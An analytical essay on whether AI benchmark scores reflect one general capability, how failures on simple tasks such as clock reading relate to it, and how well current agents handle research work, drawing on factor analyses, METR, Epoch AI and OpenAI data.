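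Competition mathematics scores still correlated positively with graduate-level science scores (0.59), and school arithmetic scores with programming scores (0.53). This suggests two weak groupings besides the general pattern, although 19 models are too few to be confident about them.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used more recent models, from a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot covers 12 benchmarks, including tests of professional work and of AI agents that use tools. Zhu's main sample had 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons. The main results are based on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

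The average rank correlation was 0.79. Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor, and adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

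Zhu also kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89 with complete scores. The first factor then accounted for 90.2% of the shared variance before the adjustment for date and about 66% after it. Removing seven rows raised the starting figure by 16 points, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In both versions, though, the first factor still accounted for more than half of the shared variance after the adjustment.

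### One factor, three or eight

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, and Zhu found one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight across 60 models and 44 tasks, including general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, specialised knowledge, and graduate-level reasoning. These studies disagree less than they appear to, because they used different tests and different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors.

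The rules depend on each component's eigenvalue, which measures its size in units of a single test's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Accidental correlations can push an eigenvalue above 1 even in random data, so parallel analysis generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real data. It keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding random ones, which is usually a stricter test than Kaiser's rule.

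In Zhu's data, the first factor had an eigenvalue of 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below both its random threshold of 1.57 and the cutoff of 1 used in Kaiser's rule, so both rules kept one factor. A third rule, which adds a factor only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for complexity, gave four factors from the same scores. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and settled on eight factors. They describe eight as a balance between several considerations, not a uniquely correct number.

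Their eight factors were fairly stable, and all reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random. But some were only weakly connected to the tasks. The strongest loading on the factor they named social and ethical judgment was only 0.38, so the factor explained about 14% of the variance in the task most closely tied to it.

The choice of tests also determines which factors can appear. Burnell and colleagues included several text-prediction tests, which formed a separate factor. Ilić and Gignac included no such tests, so they could not have found that factor. Similarly, a factor analysis of exam questions can't show whether choosing research directions is a separate ability.

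Studies also differ in whether they let factors correlate. Burnell and colleagues did, and their comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51. After adjusting for date, Zhu extracted three factors, which was more than the usual rules supported. They roughly corresponded to agentic work, academic knowledge, and hard physics and reasoning, and the third correlated with the other two at 0.67 and 0.72. With correlations that high, the choice between describing three related abilities and describing one general ability with three branches is largely a matter of taste. Maimon and colleagues used a method in which factors cannot correlate, so any general ability was spread across all eight factors.

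A more practical test is whether extra factors help predict scores the analysis hasn't seen. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%, which reduced the remaining squared error by about a sixth. The gain was slightly larger on the other eight benchmarks, so it was not limited to professional work.

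These figures come from linear methods, which predicted best. With two methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than the simple average. The hidden benchmarks were also closely similar to some of the other 11. For example, the data included two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line, and one version could help predict the other. Zhu notes that hiding the whole group of professional and agentic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test.

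Even so, the results are consistent with one score explaining most of how models rank, with a few narrower differences adding a little. More detail doesn't always improve predictions. For 13 models, Maimon and colleagues compared their results with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The average of the eight factors had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the site's rankings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to a few tasks that closely resemble what Arena users ask for. A profile of separate skills may still help someone choose a model for a particular job.

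### What the remaining correlation can show

Among models of similar size or release date, those that do better on one benchmark still tend to do better on others. Kearns's adjusted correlation of 0.48 means that scores on one test explain about 23% of the variance in scores on another, and Krakauer's 0.71 means about 50%. Those figures come from different models and tests, so the difference between them is hard to interpret. With either correlation, a model's score on one test is useful evidence about its score on another, but many exceptions are possible.

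Someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs the adjusted correlation, because release date can't help tell them apart. The raw correlation applies when comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model, but in that case the better model is usually obvious without a benchmark.

If general ability has improved from year to year, adjusting for date removes some of the ability that researchers want to measure. The adjustment can also remove too little, because a company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will probably do better on most tests. Zhu tried to account for this by also adjusting for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, but only 58 models had the necessary data. Adjusting for both date and compute reduced the first factor's share by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points for date alone. Zhu thinks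 this is probably because later models also use more compute, and this small sample doesn't separate the two effects.

None of these studies can show that AI abilities rise and fall together for a single reason, because a company that leads on many benchmarks in the same month may have improved one general ability or trained dozens of separate skills.

Krakauer looked for the cause by checking whether the same benchmarks group together in different periods. If the groups changed, the cause would more likely be changes in which models companies were building than something lasting about how models work. With each period's first component removed, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science was 0.92 in the period to March 2024 and 0.13 in the following six months. Four of the benchmarks form six pairs, and the correlations for four of those pairs kept the same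 sign, which Krakauer counts as evidence that some of the structure is real. But all four of those correlations were negative, as most tend to be after this kind of subtraction, and the two periods had only eight and seven models.

Comparing versions of a model that differ mainly in training is more informative. Burnell and colleagues tested GPT-3 ada, a small model, and a version of it that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. On the language modelling factor, ada scored −0.51 and the instruction-trained version scored −4.00, in units close to standard deviations. Their reasoning scores were almost identical, at −0.57 and −0.54. Among OpenAI's largest models, the ones trained to follow instructions scored more than three units higher than the original GPT-3 on reasoning, but only about a third of a unit higher on language modelling.

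Training could greatly change either reasoning or language modelling while leaving the other almost unchanged, which would be unlikely if one ability determined every score. But instruction training is an unusual case. It teaches a model to answer requests instead of simply continuing the text, so it is likely to make text prediction worse. Skills that developers try to improve at the same time may be much harder to separate.

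## Do scores on simple tasks follow general capability?

Most factor analyses of AI models use tests of academic knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they don't show whether simple tasks fit the same pattern. The formula behind the ECI shows why a model with bad scores on simple tasks isn't necessarily bad at research, even if those scores rise with general capability.

### How one factor can produce a jagged profile

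Suppose that a single ability determines every score and that three models have capabilities (C) of 1, 3 and 5. A research test has a difficulty (D) of 3. A clock-reading test has a difficulty of 5, because these models happen to find clocks hard. If both tests have a steepness of 1, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − D))).

| Model's capability | Research test | Clock test |
|---|---|---|
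| 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% |

The clock-reading and research tests rank the models in the same order, and their scores have a correlation of 0.95. The best model does well at research but still misreads half the clocks. Its profile is jagged because these models do worse at reading clocks than at research, which people find much harder. A factor analysis of model scores alone can't detect this mismatch because it includes no data on people.

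A clock score can still help estimate a model's research level, as long as we know how hard both tests are for models. Rearranging the formula gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the score. A model that reads 12% of the clocks has a capability of 5 − 2 = 3, so we should expect 50% on the research test.

It is a mistake to predict the model's research score from human difficulties. Suppose that for people the clock test has a difficulty of −2 and the research test has a difficulty of 5. A person who misreads half the clocks then has a capability of −2 and an expected research score of about 0.1%. That estimate is sensible for the person, but the model with the same clock score gets 88% on the research test.

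This example assumes that one ability determines both scores. Real simple tasks vary in whether they rank models in the same order as other benchmarks.

### Trick questions and games in Epoch AI's data

SimpleBench, the set of everyday trick questions, has a weight of 0.27 in the first component of Epoch AI's analysis. So does BALROG, a collection of games that includes *NetHack*. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the largest weight, 0.30. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, has a weight of 0.23, and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has 0.19.

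The squared weights add up to 1, so SimpleBench contributes about 7% of the total and GPQA Diamond 9%. Models that do well on science questions therefore also tend to do well on trick questions about everyday life. BALROG's weight is also some evidence that whatever agency games measure is related to performance on other benchmarks, though models can still play games badly in absolute terms.

Visual tests fit the pattern less well. VPCT, in which a model predicts from a picture where a ball will roll, is not among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights. It has a weight of −0.28 on the weak second component that separates Claude models from OpenAI's.

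### Three tests from psychology

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) suspected that standard benchmarks miss more basic abilities. They analysed 156 models' scores on ten of these benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it. They then built a separate benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use with people.

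Raven's Progressive Matrices show a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker works out what belongs there. In the Spatial Working Memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find a hidden token. Each time they find it, it moves to a box that hasn't held it before, so they need to remember where it has been. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. They infer the rule from feedback, and it later changes without warning.

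The researchers made text and picture versions of all three. For the box search, the score is

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses).

A model that finds 6 of 8 tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56.

Ten models took the tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best models matched or beat people on the text versions, but models generally did worse with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it searched boxes for tokens using pictures alone, and 0.99 when it also had a text description of the boxes. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, whereas people struggle to remember it. But the higher score could also mean that GPT-5 misread the pictures and could otherwise do the task.

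Repeated attempts could also give very different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box search, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs. One bad run would have been a poor guide even to the same model's next score on the same test.

The human comparison is based on very few people. Eleven young adults took the box and card tests. They averaged 0.90 on the box search from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could. Nine people tried the text version of the matrices and got only 43–44% right, while GPT-5 got 54–61%. Guessing would give 12.5% in the multiple-choice format. The text matrices are therefore not a simple task. People do much better with pictures, with a reported average of 81% for the original puzzle set.

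Across the ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The rough 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.97, so the relationship is probably substantial but could be much weaker than 0.86. The picture version of the matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 among the six models that had scores on both. Six models are too few to establish a separate visual ability, but the figures show that the overall score can correlate strongly with standard benchmarks even when one of its tests does not.

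The researchers also ranked the test versions by how hard they were for each model. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, this ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as the typical agreement between two people (0.79). For the other eight models, the correlations were near zero or negative. More capable models may come to have difficulty with the same things as people, but two models are not much evidence for this.

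### Many easy tasks are a better guide than one

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio et al., 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort, such as adding three numbers or counting the zeros in a 15-by-10 table. Each model attempted every task 20 times, working from a screenshot.

Average scores followed capability fairly closely. The companies' best models scored above 80%, while the weakest scored around 60%. Newer models usually beat older ones in the same product line. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 21 points higher than GPT-5.

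Individual tasks were much less consistent. Every model got every addition problem right, so addition scores did not separate the best model from the worst. The average score was 37% for copying a string of nine symbols and 27% for counting zeros, though Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time. Picking the best model for each task would have given a score of 93.1%, compared with 82.5% for the best single model.

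The low scores may partly reflect a length limit in the experiment. Belotti and colleagues marked any answer longer than 2,048 tokens as wrong, counting the model's reasoning. A model that went through 150 cells one at a time could have exceeded that limit.

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results when they tested how well 22 models understand people's minds. They used 46 kinds of task, many from child psychology. Overall accuracy rose from 45–55% for the Llama 2 models of 2023 to more than 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max in late 2025. Most models scored 80–95% on questions about emotions and desires, but the median score was only about 20% on questions about what another person can perceive.

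Each question had four options, so guessing would have given 25%. A score below that suggests models favored particular wrong answers, perhaps because they failed to switch to the other person's viewpoint. The models also had to answer immediately, so the results don't show how well they would do with time to reason.

There is a statistical reason why averages across many tasks follow capability better than single tasks do. Suppose each task has a loading of λ on general capability, and that whatever else affects each task is unrelated to the others. The average of k such tasks has a correlation with capability of

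r = √(kλ² / (1 + (k − 1)λ²)).

If λ is 0.5, a single task shares 25% of its variance with capability, but the average of eight tasks shares 73%, because the quirks of individual tasks partly cancel out. A viral failure comes from one task, often attempted only once, so it is much less informative than a broad test of simple tasks.

### Clock reading within a year and over several years

ClockBench consists of 180 pictures of analogue clocks. When it launched in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of them correctly, while five people averaged 89.1% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). The Decoder reports that ClockBench's creator keeps the full set of pictures private, which makes it harder for companies to train on the answers.

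Early scores bore little relation to general capability. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat read 32.8% of the clocks correctly, while GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons at much greater length, read only 11.1%. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4%, but the version trained to reason before answering scored 14.4%. Each gap is about 40 clocks, far too many to be due to chance.

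Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* that, in April 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest score for reading clocks, at 50.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest. Yet Opus 4.6's long time horizon on software tasks had led one sceptic to concede a bet. Choosing an AI research assistant by its clock-reading score that spring could therefore have ruled out one of the best models.

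Over a longer period, clock reading has improved along with other capabilities. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 66.7%, compared with a human baseline of 90.7%. The correlation with capability is therefore likely to look much stronger across several years of models than among models released at about the same time.

Illingworth thinks clock reading improved because a clock face has a definite right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. Researchers have raised models' clock-reading scores by training them on pictures of clocks. A higher score may therefore reflect a fix for that one task, as with counting the letters in "strawberry", more than general capability.

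### Adding people to the scale

An extension of the ECI includes nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale can't describe both people and models well, because if a model's C is higher than a person's, the ECI formula gives the model a higher expected score on every benchmark. But skilled people without specialist training score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, where the best model in the data scores 94.6%. On puzzles such as ARC-AGI, most people score close to 100%, while many models have done much worse.

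The extension therefore estimates four skills for each model or group of people:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(Σaₖθₖ − D))).

Here θₖ is the level of skill k, aₖ is how much the benchmark depends on that skill, and g is the score from guessing. The four skills are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and answering the kinds of questions found in older benchmarks.

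At the end of August 2026, the leading models outperformed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities. On fluid intelligence, they were probably above the average person but below experts, and were on course to match experts by spring 2027. People were ahead on the older questions, but only because nobody had tested the newest models on them.

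The scientific result comes largely from broad recall, and every model since 2023 has scored above the human groups on that skill. This is not evidence that models surpassed scientists at research three years ago.

The data also include only 6% of the possible scores, or about six for each model or group. To get a stable answer, the method assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new models in a series usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of its ten runs gave a different solution, in which the leading models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. But the four-skill version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores left out of the fitting, so describing people and models together seems to require more than one number.

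In the formula, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. A version in which each benchmark required every skill did not produce a stable result. The data therefore don't establish whether a serious weakness would hold back a model that was excellent at everything else.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

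| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher, but it made no progress at storing new memories. A large general improvement can leave a basic weakness in place. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all abilities equally to favour breadth, so the score doesn't reflect how much each ability matters for a particular job. A model with full marks in everything except long-term storage would score 90, whether that gap ruined its research or made no difference. They say that their score does not directly predict automation.

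Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index that measures how uneven a model is relative to people. If zᵢ is the number of human standard deviations by which a model is above or below the human average on task i, then

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N),

where z̄ is the model's average across the N tasks. They cap each z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate the index.

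In an illustration using a mathematics competition and ARC-AGI puzzles, J fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, while the average score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 standard deviations above the human mean. J fell because Gemini 3 Pro improved more on the task where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been weak, which made its performance more even across the two tasks.

The cap can hide unevenness among high scores. A model that scored 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 10 above on another would have a J of 0, the same as a model with perfectly even abilities. J could therefore fall as models improve, even if their abilities were actually becoming more uneven. Morris and colleagues add that a peak or dip on a cognitive test is hard to interpret until researchers have checked that such tests predict performance on practical tasks.

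### Failures that have faded

Several well-known weaknesses shrank or disappeared by late 2026.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 41.7% (o1-preview) | 86.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 83.7% |
| ClockBench | 13.3% (September 2025) | 66.7% (September 2026) | 90.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026) | 100% |

On SimpleBench, o1-preview and 12 other models once all scored much lower than people. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4%, and SimpleBench lists Claude Fable at 81.9%. Tabbit's description of the public leaderboard puts Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, three points above the human baseline. That baseline comes from only nine people, so the lead doesn't show that models are better than people at these questions, but the earlier gap of more than 40 points has closed.

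ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. At launch, people could solve every game and leading models scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that created the games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

Part of that rise came from how ARC Prize ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between steps.

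With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is evidence against it having succeeded by trying everything. ARC Prize still doesn't regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Models' ARC-AGI-2 scores predicted their ranking on ARC-AGI-3 fairly well, but were a poor guide to their ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize's results include 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both tests, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 scored 2.5 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 and 92 points higher on ARC-AGI-3, although different setups may account for some of that difference.

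### Failures that persist

Many of the remaining weaknesses involve images. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many picture problems that the best models of 2025 had failed to solve. But their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's.

Models are also unreliable at interpreting scientific images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about such images, along with tools for inspecting them. In November the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 correctly on all three attempts. Using the tools more often did not necessarily help, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 used them 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59%. These questions are harder than reading a clock, so the results show that models' weakness with images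 extends beyond simple tasks.

Drawing is another persistent problem. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image generators to draw three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Twenty current models got all three right in 34% of their images. Watches in advertisements usually show 10:10, and when the prompt gave no time, a larger group of models set all three clocks to 10:10 in 67% of images. Describing the positions of the hands in words did not help, but including a drawing of the correct dial raised the current models' success rate to 75%.

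As with the altered riddles, the system gives a familiar answer instead of the right one. This result is weaker evidence about research automation, because a company can use one system to draw pictures and another to write code and design experiments, and the second may not have the same weakness.

### Why people hear about the failures

In November 2026, a challenge to draw 13 eggs spread on Chinese social media. Sina's *为啥AI画不明白13个鸡蛋* ("Why AI can't draw 13 eggs properly", 2026) describes models that drew 12, 15 or 16 eggs, or eggs that were stuck together. In June, Allan (2026), in *New study reveals top AI models completely fail classic 'Stroop' psychological attention*, covered a test in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word. The headline raised the question of whether the result exposed "a fundamental flaw in AI thinking". A test that AI passed easily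 would probably have attracted less attention.

This selection effect can make a weak model look better than a strong one. Suppose the strong model passes 95 of 100 simple tasks and the weak one passes 80. If their failures are unrelated, the weak model will pass about four of the five tasks that the strong model fails. Someone who heard only about those five would think the weak model was far better, because it scores about 80% on them and the strong model scores 0%. If instead the weak model also fails everything that the strong one fails, both score 0% on the five tasks, and the tasks can't rank them.

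Some benchmark designers select tasks in a similar way from the start. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the questions were meant to be relatively easy for people but challenging for the models of the time. ARC Prize designs each new version of its puzzles to measure what AI still can't do as well as people. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but models score low on them at first partly because the tasks were designed to be hard for AI. People can keep finding new simple tasks that AI fails even while models solve nearly all the earlier ones.

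One way to reduce this bias is to use tasks that people chose for other reasons. The best models did well overall on one such set, the economists' eight effort tasks.

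## Does AI research need the abilities that fail?

Testing a model on a broad set of simple tasks can reveal a real weakness, but the weakness only matters for research if research depends on the same ability. For example, a colour-blind person may have trouble wiring a plug but no trouble keeping accounts.

### Rating what a task demands

A team led by the University of Cambridge developed ADeLe ("AI Evaluation with Demand Levels"), a way to compare what tasks require with what a model can do, and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes its three steps.

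1. Rate each task in a large collection on 18 dimensions, such as attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. Each rating measures how much the task demands of that kind.
2. Have a model attempt the tasks. Its successes and failures at different levels of demand form an ability profile.
3. Rate a new task on the same dimensions and compare its demands with the profile to predict whether the model will succeed.

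An average benchmark score can't support this kind of prediction. Two models might both score 70%, one missing questions because it lacks specialist knowledge and the other because it loses track of long arguments. On a task that needs a lot of reasoning and little knowledge, the first would probably do much better.

The team applied ADeLe to the dispute over whether AI models can reason and concluded that both sides were partly right. Some reasoning tests need only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic, abstraction and deep knowledge of a subject, so the same model can pass one and fail another. The team also found that benchmarks often test abilities their designers didn't intend. One example is the reasoning puzzles that models failed because they misread the pictures.

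According to Cambridge Judge Business School, ADeLe accurately predicts whether a model will succeed or fail on specific new tasks, including unfamiliar ones. That accuracy is only impressive if it beats a simple guess, because always predicting success is right 90% of the time for a model that succeeds at 90% of tasks.

The method also has limits as a guide to research. It works best if tasks with the same ratings are about equally hard for a model. But the altered riddles were hard mainly because they resembled famous ones, and a rater could easily miss the resemblance. A research project is also more than a list of tasks with fixed demands, because part of the work is deciding which tasks to do. A model could succeed at every task it chose and still learn nothing useful.

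### Counting letters and noticing errors

Three made-up scales from 0 to 5 show how the same logic applies to simple failures. Each of the first three rows gives one task's demands, and the last row gives a model's abilities.

| | Spelling | Programming | Spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a word | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed up a program that comes with tests | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Interpret a surprising result | 0 | 2 | 4 |
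| **Model's ability** | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The model should be able to speed up the program but not do the other two tasks. If its developer raised its spelling ability to 5, it would count letters correctly but be no better at research. If the developer instead raised its ability to spot errors to 4, it could interpret the surprising result.

Research requires spotting errors at almost every stage. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes to a training method. Five are real improvements, and another ten only look like improvements because of bugs. If the agent catches nine of the ten bugs, six apparent improvements remain, and five of them are real. If it catches only two, 13 remain, and 38% of them are real. Running ten times as many experiments would find more real improvements, but 62% of the apparent ones would still be false unless the agent used some of the experiments to check its earlier results.

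Even writing a program, the usual workaround for letter counting, depends on spotting errors, because the model must first identify its own count as unreliable.

### Checkable work and judgement

Recent evaluations of research work, including one METR reported on 20 November 2026, have found a large difference in AI performance between tasks that a computer can score and tasks that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities AI research draws on are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than its original ones, and models continued to improve exponentially on work with checkable answers.

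The results were worse on judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgement. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, set a difficulty that separates current models, and anticipate ways a model could score highly without having the ability. A program can check whether the evaluation runs, but not whether its results would be useful.

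Models are also improving at evaluation design. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings could be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use. Plenty of human ideas for evaluations are bad, so it would also help to know how often METR's researchers find a human colleague's proposal useful. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

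Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tried to automate its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) evaluated six leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, in five categories that included graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the models by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, yet it produced a chart too crowded to read.

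Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. Suppose an output must meet ten requirements, and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each requirement would produce an acceptable output about 1% of the time. It would need about 93% per requirement to succeed half the time, and 99% to succeed nine times out of ten. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why a model can improve for a long time before anyone can stop checking its work, and then become useful fairly suddenly.

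The researchers have already removed basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If an evaluation drops tasks that models have learned to do, its average score will understate how much of the original work the models can take over.

### Tasks of the same length can differ greatly

A time horizon of several hours on METR's tasks may suggest that AI can usually handle an afternoon of a researcher's work. Data from OpenAI suggest otherwise. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents in their normal work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

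| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run a finished model and deliver its answers (inference and serving). Few people would have predicted this gap from a list of simple failures.

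The figures for different lengths also suggest that success depends on more than length. If an agent had the same chance of failing in each hour of work, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would then imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual figure was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the actual figure was 13%. One explanation is that agents can do some kinds of task at almost any length but fail early on others. Researchers may also give agents a long task only when they expect them to succeed.

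OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better choices of task could explain part of the improvement since March. An agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks would score 52% on an equal mix. If researchers assigned four monitoring tasks for every serving task, its score would rise to 68% even if the agent had not improved.

OpenAI announced in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The later figures don't contradict this, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail most of those that take an afternoon. According to the post, people still set research priorities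 and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied too much on tidy benchmark tasks. Naam compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The lengths implied by METR's tasks and the models' ECI scores were 33 times those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those for Google's.

Some of this gap could come from tasks that nobody could complete as assigned, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. Impossible requests therefore shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. But OpenAI's agents were below 50% on tasks of two to four hours, so a gap remains even at the 50% standard.

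OpenAI's researchers also criticised agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop", or low-quality output, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Those interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas. Agents can evidently contribute important ideas while producing a lot of poor work, as long as someone can pick out the good ideas.

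### Which features make a task hard for AI

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that, in general, agents do best at software engineering tasks that need little new thinking and whose results can be checked easily and with few resources. This would explain why agents do better at coding than at designing evaluations.

If Greenblatt's description is right, agents should succeed more often at tasks with these features than at other tasks that take people equally long. A researcher tested this on METR's time-horizon tasks by having GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and grade the task on about 25 features. These included whether an agent could easily check its exact score, whether the task could require abandoning a partly working solution, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it.

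The researcher then calculated how surprising each model's result was:

residual = actual success rate − success rate predicted from human time.

If a model's time-horizon curve predicts 60% success on one-hour tasks and the model succeeds 80% of the time on one of them, the residual is 0.20. Averaging each task's residual across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed which tasks were easier or harder for AI than expected from their length.

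The features explained very little. The three that the researcher had chosen as most promising before running the full analysis all had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Of the others, only "known approaches are enough" had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of the three measures. This is weak evidence, even though the significance test allowed for the number of features, which makes a fluke less likely.

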